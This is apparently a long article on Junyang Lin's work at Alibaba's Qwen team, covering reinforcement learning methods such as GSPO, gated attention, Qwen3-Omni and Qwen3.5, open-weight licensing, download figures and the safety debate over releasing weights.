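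Other developers came to the opposite conclusion and combined the two modes in a single model. Lin mentions Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese models GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. In his view, a combined model works only if it offers a smooth range of effort, rather than a switch between two separate styles of behaviour. In *Native Hybrid Thinking Models*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to decide from the question whether to reason at all, a choice that Qwen3 had left to its users.

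## Reinforcement learning, attention and agents, mid-2025 to March 2026

In July 2025, Alibaba split Qwen3 into direct-answer and reasoning models and trained both with a new reinforcement learning method, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). In a post about GSPO, the Qwen team credited it with part of the improvement in those models and in Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from the same month. The six works Lin selected for his homepage include GSPO, Qwen3-Coder and a small change to attention that Alibaba later built into Qwen3.5, the last model family it released before he left.

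### Why the older method became unstable

GSPO replaced GRPO, in which a model writes a group of answers to each problem and training makes the tokens of the better answers more probable. Long answers are slow to generate, so developers generate a large batch, divide it into parts and update the model after each part. From the second part on, the model learns from answers written by a slightly older version of itself.

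The usual correction for this is importance sampling, which weights each sample by its new probability divided by its old one. Suppose the old model chose "lamp" and "light" half the time each, and the updated model would choose "lamp" 60% of the time. In 100 samples from the old model, each word appears about 50 times. Weights of 1.2 for "lamp" and 0.8 for "light" turn those counts into about 60 and 40, which is what the updated model would have produced. With only one sample, though, the correction just multiplies that sample by 1.2 or 0.8.

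Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that GRPO misapplies importance weights at every token. GRPO has only one sampled token at each point in an answer, so the weight adds noise without correcting anything, and the noise builds up over thousands of tokens.

Clipping is meant to keep training stable, but it limits the weights on one side only. At the team's settings, weights could range from 0 to 1.27 for tokens in a good answer, and from 0.8 up with no limit for tokens in a bad one. A token in a bad answer that had become ten times as probable therefore had a weight of 10. Zheng and colleagues report that models trained this way could collapse, and that going back to an earlier copy of the model and changing the settings often didn't help.

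Mixture-of-experts models had a further problem, because even a small update could change which experts were chosen and make a token's probability jump. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight experts in each of its 48 layers. After a single update, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same answer were different, or some 38 of the 384 choices per token. The team had dealt with this through Routing Replay, which recorded the old model's experts and made the updated model use the same ones when calculating the ratios. This worked, but it took extra memory and communication, and the team thought it might limit what the model could learn.

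### One ratio for the whole answer

GSPO calculates a single ratio for each answer:

s = ( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )^(1/n) = exp( (1/n) Σ log rₜ )

Here π is the probability that the updated model assigns to answer y for request x, π₀ is the probability under the older version that generated the answer, n is the number of tokens in the answer, and rₜ is the ratio for token t. The result is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The table compares the two methods on a four-token answer, using the team's clipping limits, which are 0.8 and 1.27 for GRPO and 0.9997 and 1.0004 for GSPO.

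| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probability ÷ old probability | 1.30 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GRPO weight in a good answer | 0 (clipped) | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GRPO weight in a bad answer | 1.30 | 0 (clipped) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GSPO weight in either | 1.00025 | 1.00025 | 1.00025 | 1.00025 |

The product of the four ratios is 1.001, and its fourth root is 1.00025. The answer as a whole is about as probable as before, so GSPO keeps every token and weights them equally. GRPO drops one token and gives another an unusual weight because of changes in token probability that nearly cancel out across the answer.

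GSPO clips whole answers. If a good answer of 1,000 tokens has become 1.35 times as probable, s is the 1,000th root of 1.35, or 1.0003, and training uses the answer. If it has become 1.65 times as probable, s is 1.0005, which is above the limit, and training ignores all 1,000 tokens. Without the root, long answers would exceed any fixed limit far more easily than short ones. The guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that nothing is clipped if GRPO's limit of 0.2 is kept, and that almost every answer is clipped if the root is left out.

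Zheng and colleagues tested GSPO on a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B, dividing each batch into four parts. GSPO trained steadily without Routing Replay and, for the same computing time, did better than GRPO with Routing Replay on AIME 2024 and two programming tests. The paper shows these results as curves without final scores, so the size of the lead is hard to state.

GSPO also clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that GRPO's signal was mostly noise. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) instead attributes the faster learning to the clipping itself, which discards answers from which the model has drifted. It tested this on the same Qwen model by removing GSPO's weights and keeping its clipping, and the learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped. This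 is expected from the formula, since a weight so close to 1 changes almost nothing. In practice, GSPO gives every token in an answer equal weight and discards answers whose probability has changed too much.

Lin is the last of the paper's twelve authors. The corresponding authors are Chujie Zheng, who is also listed first, and Bowen Yu.

### Later tests of GSPO

The largest outside comparison mostly favors GSPO. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study led from Meta. GSPO reached a much higher final level of performance than DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO. Because the model was dense, more stable expert routing can't explain the gain.

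But CISPO, a method from the Chinese company MiniMax, did marginally better than GSPO late in training, even though it weights each token separately, as GRPO does. It caps large weights instead of dropping the tokens. If weighting by token were the basic flaw in GRPO, CISPO should have had the same trouble. Khatri and colleagues also found that GSPO's published clipping limits didn't work well for their model, which needed limits about ten times as wide. Once the limits were the right order of magnitude, their exact values hardly mattered, whereas DAPO's final performance depended heavily on its clipping limits.

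The evidence for GSPO on mixture-of-experts models is mixed. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) argues that GSPO hides changes in routing without stopping them, and that clipping whole answers can waste useful tokens. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that GSPO failed to converge consistently on the developers' mixture-of-experts model. They were comparing GSPO with their own method, though they tuned its clipping first. *What Broke & Why*, published in November 2026, still recommends GSPO as the default for these models, after a run in which it raised a score from 1.2% to nearly 30%.

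The Qwen team later revised part of the argument. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, published that December, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) examine when weighting by token is justified. (The second author is Junrong Lin; Junyang Lin is again listed last.) The exact weight for an answer is the product of its token ratios. If every ratio is close to 1, starting from 1 and adding each ratio's difference from 1 gives nearly the same result. For ratios of 1.01 and 1.02, the product is 1.0302 and this sum is 1.03, but for 1.3 and 1.5, the product is 1.95 and the sum is 1.8. Token weights are therefore a good approximation as long as the two versions of the model nearly agree.

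They may differ for two reasons. First, the model has changed since it wrote the answer. Second, developers use one program to generate answers and another to train, and small differences in rounding give slightly different probabilities. In a mixture of experts, these differences can also send a token to another expert. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) had proposed a stronger form of Routing Replay to fix this. It reuses the experts that the generating program chose, while Qwen's original version reuses those that the training program would have chosen.

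The December experiments used a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, 4,096 mathematics problems and hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. When the team updated the model only once per batch, simple token weights gave the best and most stable results, and removing them made training collapse quickly. With more updates per batch, training needed both clipping and Routing Replay. Qwen's original version of Routing Replay worked better with two updates per batch, and the stronger version worked better with four and eight.

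In July the team had presented GSPO as removing the need for Routing Replay, but in December it called replay essential. The two papers don't strictly contradict each other, because the December experiments clipped individual tokens and didn't include GSPO. GSPO was a clear improvement on plain GRPO, but it did not solve the routing problem by itself, and replay seems to help it too. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), adding the stronger version of replay raised GSPO's score from 32.25 to 34.00 when the answers were one update old, and from 31.46 to 33.13 when they were eight updates old. Alibaba used that version for Qwen3.5, according to SemiAnalysis.

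### A gate after attention

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added one step after each head, as the parallel attention calculations in a layer are called:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the head's output for a token, X is the token's vector as it enters the layer, and W is a table of learned parameters. The gate uses the same operation as Lin's 2018 summarization filter, but applies it to the output of attention rather than to the source text beforehand. If a head produces (0.8, −0.5) and the gate is (0.02, 0.05), the gated output is (0.016, −0.025), so the head has almost no effect on that token.

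Softmax makes an ordinary attention head's weights add up to 1, so the head must assign weight to some token even if no earlier token is relevant. Transformers tend to put the surplus on the first token of the text, whatever it is, which researchers call an attention sink. In Qiu and colleagues' ungated model, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer. With the gate, those figures fell to 4.8% and 4%.

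The team compared more than 30 variants. Most of the tests used a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active, trained on 400 billion tokens. The table shows some of the results, including two in which the team used extra parameters in other ways.

| Change to the model | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.8 | 52.9 |
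| 16 more query heads | 201 | 5.953 | 58.5 | 53.3 |
| Four more experts | 400 | 5.964 | 58.8 | 52.5 |
| Gate after attention, one value per number | 201 | 5.761 | 60.8 | 55.3 |
| Gate after attention, one value per head | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| Gate on the values | 25 | 5.820 | 59.2 | 54.0 |
| Gate on the keys | 25 | 6.016 | 59.2 | 50.5 |

The version of the gate with one value per head added 1.6 million parameters to a 15-billion-parameter model and improved it more than adding 400 million parameters of extra experts did. The gate slowed the model by less than 2%.

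Qiu and colleagues give two reasons for the improvement. First, a head multiplies each token's vector by one matrix to get a short value vector, and later multiplies the result by another matrix to restore the full length. With only averaging in between, the two multiplications are equivalent to a single one, and the short vector limits what it can express. The gate acts between them, so they no longer reduce to one. Second, the gate can suppress the heads' output, and with an average value of 0.116, it suppressed most of it.

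In one variant that helps separate these effects, the team limited the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so it could never close. The variant kept a little under half of the improvement in perplexity, at 5.900, but the attention sink came back almost completely, at 45.1%. Both reasons therefore seem to matter.

In dense models with 1.7 billion parameters, the team narrowed another part of each layer to keep the total size the same. The gate lowered perplexity from 7.499 to 7.404 after 400 billion tokens, but only from 6.180 to 6.130 after 3.5 trillion. Its effect on stability may matter more at that scale. In a deeper model trained on a trillion tokens, training at a higher learning rate failed without the gate but succeeded with it. The gated model reached a perplexity of 7.078 at the higher rate, slightly better than its 7.101 at the lower one. The ungated model's best was 7.363.

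The gate also helped with long texts. The team trained two models on passages of up to 32,768 tokens, and both scored about the same at those lengths on RULER, the test of finding information in long texts. The team then extended both models to 131,072 tokens by changing the position rotations, without further training. The table gives the RULER scores after this change.

| Text length in tokens | 4,096 | 32,768 | 65,536 | 131,072 |
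|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the gate | 82.9 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 31.7 |
| With the gate | 88.1 | 72.9 | 66.6 | 58.8 |

Qiu and colleagues suggest that ordinary models rely on the sink to regulate attention and that changing the rotations upsets it, but they acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation. A 2023 study they cite had already used a gate in smaller models to reduce extreme concentrations of attention. Their contribution was to find where the gate works best and to test it at a useful scale. The paper won a best paper award at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the main meetings in machine learning. Four of its thirteen authors share first authorship, and Lin is the last author and one of two corresponding authors.

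### Qwen3-Omni: separating understanding from speech

*Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (September 2025) describes a model that takes in text, pictures, sound and video and answers in text or speech. The report lists Lin last among the core contributors. The model has two main parts, both mixtures of experts. The Thinker, with 30 billion parameters, processes the input and writes the answer as text. The Talker, with 3 billion, turns the answer into speech.

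The Talker receives the Thinker's text and features from the sound and pictures, so its voice can suit the situation. In a translated conversation, for example, it can keep some of the original speaker's tone. Because the Thinker sends its answer as ordinary text, a developer can check or change it before the Talker speaks.

Speech has to start quickly for conversation to feel natural. The Talker generates sound in 80-millisecond pieces. For each piece, it predicts one code, a small network adds the codes for finer detail, and another network immediately turns them all into a sound wave. The team calculates that the first sound could come 234 milliseconds after the user stops: 72 to prepare the input, 88 for the Thinker's first token, 57 for the Talker's, and 17 for the remaining steps. With six conversations running on the same hardware, the delay rises to about 1.2 seconds.

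The team reports that Qwen3-Omni achieved the best results of any open model on 32 of 36 audio and audio-visual tests. On clear English recordings, it got 1.22% of words wrong, compared with 1.39% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-Transcribe. A separate version that reasons before answering got 2.22% wrong.

The report's boldest claim is that the model learned to process images and audio without performing worse elsewhere. InterBERT, OFA and the theory of modality competition had all given reasons to doubt this was possible. To test the claim, the team pretrained three models of the same size: one on text, one for vision, and an "Omni" model that also learned from audio. The team matched the text and image data and the training schedule across the models.

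The Omni model scored higher than the text model on seven of 13 language tests, lower on five and the same on one. Its largest loss was one point. It beat the vision model on nine of 12 tests. These results are good evidence that a pretrained model can learn from text, visual and audio data without much loss, which the team attributes to mixing the data from early in pretraining. Text training improved vision and hearing, but the team saw no measurable benefit to language from adding visual and audio data.

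The finished models are another matter. The team says that their text ability is on par with that of the text-only models from July, but its own tables show Qwen3-Omni behind on 21 of 23 comparisons. Some of the gaps are large:

| Test (%) | Text-only | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles, direct answers | 90.0 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2025, mathematics, direct answers | 61.3 | 65.0 |
| AIME 2025, mathematics, with reasoning | 85.0 | 73.7 |
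| BFCL, calling software tools, with reasoning | 72.4 | 63.2 |

The two sets of models had different post-training, so adding vision and audio may not have caused these losses. Still, anyone who needed only text was better off with the text-only models. A month after Lin left, *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) described Alibaba's next version, which kept the division between Thinker and Talker.

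### Code and robots

Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion parameters and uses 35 billion for each token. According to the team's announcement in July 2025, it was pretrained on 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them code, and an older Qwen programming model cleaned up and rewrote some of the data. Lin describes the project as work on agents that use tools and outside environments "instead of generating code in isolation". The team trained the model for this with reinforcement learning, in which it gets a software project with a fault, reads the files, makes changes, runs the program and tries again. It earns a reward if the tests pass at the end. Each attempt needs its own copy of the project on a working computer, and Alibaba Cloud ran 20,000 of these environments in parallel.

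Attempts like these can run for many steps before any reward, which makes stable training especially important. The GSPO paper includes a variant for such tasks that keeps one ratio for the whole attempt but lets developers give some steps more credit than others.

In October 2025 Lin announced on X that he had set up a small robotics team within Qwen. He argued that models that could already use tools and carry out long tasks should move from the virtual world into the physical one. The Qwen team had presented Qwen2-VL as able to operate a robot a year earlier, but this was its first robotics group.

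### Qwen3.5

Alibaba released the first Qwen3.5 model in February 2026, just before the Lunar New Year. It has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token, or about 4%, compared with 9% for the largest Qwen3. Each layer has 512 experts, and each token goes to ten of them and to one shared expert. Qwen2.5 also used shared experts, but the team dropped them for Qwen3.

The larger change was to attention. Ordinary attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the model has to store keys and values for the entire text. According to its Hugging Face description, Qwen3.5 397B A17B uses ordinary attention in only 15 of its 60 layers, and those have the gate from Qiu and colleagues' paper. The other 45 use Gated DeltaNet, which other researchers published in 2024.

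A Gated DeltaNet head keeps a table S of fixed size and updates it with every token:

S(new) = α S (I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ

Here k and v are the token's key and value, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old table is kept, and β sets how strongly the new token changes it. The head looks up the table's entry for the key and moves it toward the new value. If the entry is 0.2, the new value is 0.9, α is 1 and β is 0.5, the entry becomes 0.55. To read from the table, the head multiplies it by the token's query.

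Based on the figures on Hugging Face, each ordinary attention layer stores 1,024 numbers per token, or 268 million for a text of 262,144 tokens, the longest the model accepts without adjustment. A Gated DeltaNet layer stores about one million numbers however long the text is. At that length, the 60 layers together need roughly a quarter of the memory they would need with ordinary attention throughout. Gated DeltaNet's fixed-size table can't hold every detail of a long text, so the team kept ordinary attention in every fourth layer.

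Alibaba had tried this design in 2025 with Qwen3-Next, which had 80 billion parameters. According to The Kaitchup, a newsletter on running models cheaply, Qwen3-Next did worse than the dense Qwen3-32B but had trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion. The newsletter presents Qwen3.5 as proof that the design works at a larger scale. Qwen3.5 does show that a strong model can use mostly Gated DeltaNet layers. It is harder to tell whether those layers reduce quality without a model that has the same training and ordinary attention throughout.

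Qwen3.5 also handles text, pictures and video in one model, and was trained on text and pictures together from an early stage. In 2023, Qwen-VL had instead added pictures to an already trained language model. The new approach is consistent with the Qwen3-Omni finding that mixing types of data early in training does little harm to language performance.

VentureBeat reported that Alibaba claimed at the release that the model beat its own Qwen3-Max, which has over a trillion parameters, on several benchmarks. Medium-sized models followed later in February, and four small ones with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters followed in March. The two larger ones rivalled much bigger models at the time. Competition was close even among Chinese companies, and Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* lists new models from three of them in the three weeks before the release. As of December 2026, the strongest public models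 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Chinese open-weight families such as Qwen are at least some months behind them.

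## Releasing Qwen's weights, 2023 to 2026

On 3 August 2023 Alibaba published the weights of two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, one of them trained for chat. According to The Decoder, Alibaba was the first major Chinese technology company to release a language model's weights. By the time Lin left, it had released the weights of about 400 Qwen models. It withheld the training data and the largest models, and its early licences limited what others could do with the weights.

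### What outsiders could download

Lin explained why the team released small models in a January 2026 talk, abridged and translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). The team had built a 1.8-billion-parameter model for its own experiments, because testing every idea on a 7-billion-parameter one cost too much. When a junior colleague suggested publishing it, Lin objected that the model was almost unusable. The colleague answered that many master's and doctoral students couldn't afford experiments on the larger model, and that a small one would help them graduate on time. Phone makers later asked for models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. By 2025 the open models ranged from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters.

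The team also released versions compressed by quantization, which rounds a model's parameters so that each needs fewer than the usual 16 bits (two bytes). Four bits allow only 16 different values, so the program splits the parameters into small groups and gives each group its own scale. If the scale is 0.1, a parameter of 0.37 becomes the whole number 4, which the program later reads as 0.4. The rounding usually makes the model slightly less accurate. *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 as 4.57 GB, or 1.27 GB after quantization. The largest Qwen3.5 takes up 807 GB unquantized.

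In the 2025 talk that AI Engineer reproduces, Lin said the team supplied quantized models in several formats because users needed them. The formats included GGUF, which is common on personal computers, and MLX, for Apple's machines. A copy of the instructions for the first Qwen models covers vLLM, a program for serving a model to many users, and several methods of further training.

LoRA, one of those methods, is why derivative models are so cheap to make. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to each table of them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, the correction can be the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Training then adjusts only 65,536 numbers, 0.4% of the original table's 16.8 million. The developer can publish the correction by itself.

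Alibaba released much less of what someone would need to rebuild Qwen. Lin said in the 2026 talk that the code repository held basically just some scripts. Alibaba sold access to its largest models, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, but did not publish their weights. Stanford CRFM gave the company no points for naming the public data sets, web crawler or licensed sources behind its training data, but gave it credit for disclosing the total amount of data and which older Qwen models had generated some of it. Under the privacy terms of Qwen Chat, the team's chat service, Alibaba may use de-identified user content to improve its models.

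### From custom terms to Apache 2.0

The first release came under Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement* (2023). It let people use, change and redistribute the models free of charge, including in commercial products, but a company whose product had more than 100 million monthly users had to ask for a separate licence. The agreement also banned using the models or their output to improve any other large language model, such as Llama, unless it was derived from Qwen.

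In June 2024 the team moved most of Qwen2 to Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the material if they keep the legal notices. The team said the 72-billion-parameter models would stay on the old terms (quoted in Willison, 2024, *Wednesday, 4th September 2024*). The split confused at least one user, who had read on Twitter that the model was under Apache 2.0 and asked about it on Hugging Face (migtissera, *Licence?*).

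The exceptions changed with each generation:

| Release | Licence for most open models | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 2023 | Tongyi Qianwen licence | 1.8 billion: research licence |
| Qwen2, June 2024 | Apache 2.0 | 72 billion: Tongyi Qianwen licence |
| Qwen2.5, September 2024 | Apache 2.0 | 3 billion: research licence; 72 billion: Qwen licence |
| Qwen3, April 2025 | Apache 2.0 | None among the first eight models |
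| Qwen3.5, February 2026 | Apache 2.0 | None among the open models |

Alibaba Cloud's research licence, first published as the *Tongyi Qianwen RESEARCH LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2023), did not cover commercial use. That suited the students for whom the team released the 1.8-billion-parameter model. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 came under the company's *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which kept the limit of 100 million users. According to *More, Better Open Source Options*, commercial users of the 3-billion-parameter model also needed a special arrangement.

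Alibaba had a clear reason to restrict the 72-billion-parameter models, because they were the strongest it gave away and the most useful to a large competitor. The restriction on the 3-billion-parameter model is harder to explain. Phone makers had asked for models of about that size, so Alibaba may have hoped to charge them, but this is a guess.

In his 2025 talk, Lin said the team tried to use the Apache 2.0 licence for most models so that businesses could change them without asking permission. Most Qwen models did have that licence, including all the Qwen3 models he was presenting.

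### Who decided to release them

The former Alibaba staff who credited Zhou Chang and Lin with the push for open models also told 36Kr, in Cheng's translation, that China's big technology companies were still debating in 2023 whether to release their models. Insiders instead told Caixin that Zhou Jingren, the cloud unit's technology chief, defined the strategy. This account comes from Caixin's AI-generated digest, where the phrase "rather than Lin alone" suggests that Lin also had a role.

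The accounts are compatible. The weights were expensive to produce, so a senior executive almost certainly had to approve giving them away. Zhou Jingren also gave the public explanation in the August 2023 announcement, which Thailand4 reposted. He said Alibaba wanted to help more developers and smaller businesses benefit from generative AI.

The evidence for Lin's part in carrying out the policy is better. The file history that Qwen (2024) published with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 shows that Lin's account made the first commit, or recorded change to the project's files, on 22 May 2024, 16 days before the release. So Lin was still setting up release pages himself shortly before he took over the team. Another team member's account updated the licence file on 31 May, but the history can't show who chose the licence.

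Lin's story about the 1.8-billion-parameter model suggests that the team helped decide which models to publish, and shows that he did not initially favour every release. Willison calls him key to the open-weight releases from 2024 onwards, which fits the date when he probably became technical lead.

Lin also presented the models publicly, including in a keynote at a 2025 workshop on open science (Lin (2025), in *Keynote Talk 2*). According to a Chinese commentary, 字母榜's *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026), he led Qwen's open releases and was its chief spokesman. The commentary is less reliable on Qwen's early history, since it dates the project's start to 2020.

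Zhou Jingren most likely decided whether Alibaba would release Qwen's weights and which models it would sell instead. Zhou Chang and Lin argued for the releases, and Lin later shaped much of what the team published, such as the range of sizes and formats.

### Downloads and derivatives

Alibaba's published totals for downloads and derivative models rose quickly. In September 2025 the company counted over 600 million downloads and 170,000 derivatives, according to Fintech News Hong Kong, but these figures also included Wan, its family of image and video generators. China Daily (2026) reported more than 180,000 derivatives in January. By March the totals had passed a billion downloads and 200,000 derivatives, and Alibaba Cloud repeated these figures when it released Qwen3.6. In August Alibaba announced 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivatives, and Liu Dayiheng, the new head of Qwen, cited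 the same figures at a company conference in September.

Two counts from outside Alibaba cover only the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 language models from many developers. Hugging Face published its own figures in August, and eWeek reported them in *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026).

| Date | Downloads | Derivatives | Coverage |
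|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over 600 million | 170,000 | Alibaba's total for Qwen and Wan |
| March 2026 | Over 1 billion | Over 200,000 | Alibaba's total for Qwen |
| March 2026 | 942 million | – | Qwen language models on Hugging Face |
| January to July 2026 | 2.045 billion | 151,448 | Hugging Face; downloads for these months only |
| August and September 2026 | Over 3 billion | Over 300,000 | Alibaba's total for Qwen |

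Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, says that all 3 billion downloads took place in the previous six months. eWeek, which reports the same company statement, calls the figure a cumulative total across platforms. A cumulative total fits the other numbers much better. The 600 million figure from September 2025 and Hugging Face's 2.045 billion for early 2026 add up to about 2.65 billion, and the remaining 350 million or so could plausibly have come from late 2025 and from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

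Hugging Face's download counts don't measure how many people use a model. Its *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts requests for particular files, by default a small settings file. Even a HEAD request counts, which asks for a file's details without fetching its contents, and repeat downloads by the same user are not removed. If a program checks for a new version each time it starts, and an automatic test starts it 100 times a day, one developer may add 100 downloads a day. But a company that copies a model once and serves a million customers from its own computers may add only one.

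Repeated requests raise the download counts of small models most, because programmers often use these models in automated tests. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the tracked models from OpenAI, Mistral, NVIDIA and three Chinese developers combined. Qwen is much less dominant among models with more than 250 billion parameters, where DeepSeek had 47% of downloads.

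Download totals also depend on whether sudden spikes are counted. The models Lambert and Brand tracked had over 3 billion downloads in all, but their cumulative series reaches only 2.04 billion, apparently because they filtered spikes out of the older data.

Qwen's lead in downloads may not mean an equal lead in use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, DeepSeek led the open models in January 2026 with 31.1% of tokens, followed by the phone maker Xiaomi with 27.2%. Lin said that month that Qwen had once reached second place on the service. OpenRouter covers only a small part of all use, and it doesn't count people who run models on their own machines, where small Qwen models are most useful.

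Derivatives are somewhat better evidence, because someone has to make and upload each one. Lambert and Brand left out those with five downloads or fewer and those that only repackaged a model in another format. By their count, which still includes some spam, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. According to the Hugging Face report, which Constellation Research quotes, 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day during the first seven months of 2026, so the growth did not depend only on new releases. Alibaba's total of 300,000 is about twice Hugging Face's. Derivatives on other platforms may account for the difference, but Alibaba didn't explain in its statement how it counted.

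### What Alibaba gained

Free models can bring customers to Alibaba Cloud. According to 36Kr, some companies and universities that had adopted Qwen later bought related services there when they deployed the models. The range of sizes helped, because a customer could start with a small free model and move to a larger one. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in 2025 that he wanted Qwen to become the "operating system of the AI era". By then more than a million users had accessed Qwen through Model Studio, the company's paid development platform.

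Developers also found faults that the team had missed. In his 2026 talk, Lin gave the example of an image-editing model. When users asked it to remove a person from a photograph, the rest of the picture shifted slightly, which made the result useless for precise work. Lin said the team would never have thought of this problem by itself, and the team made it the focus of the next version. Feedback from users also led the team to cover more languages in Qwen3. Korean researchers told Lin that they hadn't used Qwen because it didn't understand Korean at all, and users in Pakistan kept asking for Urdu.

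The financial value of releasing Qwen's weights is hard to measure. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers pays Alibaba nothing, and one that rents Alibaba's servers might have done so anyway. Alibaba would need to know how many customers it would have had without the free models. 36Kr also calls the value difficult to measure and points out that Meta has the same problem with Llama.

Alibaba changed its approach five months after Lin left. It planned to charge the largest commercial users of its next open model, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its ‘open’ AI model*. In August 2026 it published weights for Qwen3.8-Max, the first of its Max models that outsiders could download. Under the licence, companies that provide the model to others and earn more than $50 million a year must make a commercial agreement. The free version also lacks image input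 and the full million-token context, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports. Alibaba kept the 27-billion-parameter model from the same month under Apache 2.0, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Alibaba evidently still valued free small models, but no longer expected cloud sales alone to pay for the largest ones.

### Objections to open weights

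The usual objection to calling Qwen open source is that outsiders can't rebuild it without the training data. Lambert and Brand consider "open-weight" the most precise term. Another objection is that the early licences restricted how large a user could be and what the user could build, which open-source terms don't normally do. The database that hosts Alibaba Cloud's 2023 licence classes it as "Proprietary Free".

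Apache 2.0 resolves the complaint about license terms. The lack of training data matters most to people who want to check a model, since most users can run it privately, alter it or build a product on it without the data. The weights are also enough for much research, including the experiments with random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math. But researchers who suspected that Qwen had memorized test problems had to infer it from the model's output because they couldn't search the training data for those problems.

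The safety objection to publishing weights is that nobody can recall them. If people misuse a model that runs only on Alibaba's servers, the company can block them, correct the model or switch it off. It has no such control over copies on other people's computers. The 2023 licence required users who broke its terms to delete the files, but that is little protection against someone who ignores licences. Alibaba can't withdraw the copyright permission it grants under Apache 2.0.

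Safety training doesn't solve the problem of misuse, because further training can remove a model's safeguards. The Qwen team tested Qwen2's largest chat model with unsafe requests in several languages and found it about as safe as GPT-4, according to The Decoder. Yet the American company Abacus AI made a version of Qwen, "Liberated Qwen", that answers any request. In his 2025 talk, Lin promoted the freedom to change the models and did not discuss misuse.

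Supporters of open weights usually reply that a release should be judged by the harm it adds to what people could already do. This argument is fairly strong for most of the models released under Lin. Other developers had published models of similar ability, the small ones could do little that was dangerous, and the largest needed expensive servers. Open weights also let people keep private data on their own machines and let outsiders look for faults. Even the ease of removing restrictions can be useful, since Qwen2's restrictions also kept it from discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre.

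The argument that a release adds little to what is already available gets weaker as models improve. Every developer can point to the others' releases, so freely available models can keep getting more capable without anyone having judged the new level safe. A release that looks harmless today may also become more dangerous when people find better ways to use it. Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, ranked fifth among all models on one independent index when Alibaba published its weights, so the argument is harder to make for it than for the small models of 2023.

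## The last months at Alibaba, and how much of the work was Lin's

The team that released about 400 models in under three years was fairly small. Cheng says it had slightly more than 100 core members in March 2026, and a few hundred people in total, counting the other Tongyi Lab staff involved. ByteDance's equivalent group, Seed, reportedly had close to 2,000. The two companies may not count the same jobs, but that would not explain such a large gap.

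Several Qwen employees told 36Kr that a shortage of computing power and infrastructure support had long slowed their work. At a staff meeting on 4 March 2026, some of them asked why start-ups could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while the company's own team ran short. Zhou Jingren, the head of the lab, agreed that resources were tight and blamed historical reasons. A simpler reason is probably that outside customers pay, and Alibaba Cloud can't rent out the GPUs that Qwen uses.

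The shortage was relative to ByteDance and the American labs, with which the employees were comparing themselves. The same team had trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens and used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours on a single study of reinforcement learning, which no ordinary university group could do.

### A 20% chance of leading the world

Lin made the same comparison in public on 10 January 2026, at a conference in Beijing. A moderator asked how likely it was that the leading AI company in three to five years would be Chinese. In ChinaTalk's translation, Lin called this a dangerous question, answered 20%, and added that even that was very optimistic. Liu, in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, quotes the answer as "Below 20 percent". Both versions include the remark about optimism, so "20% at most" is a fair reading.

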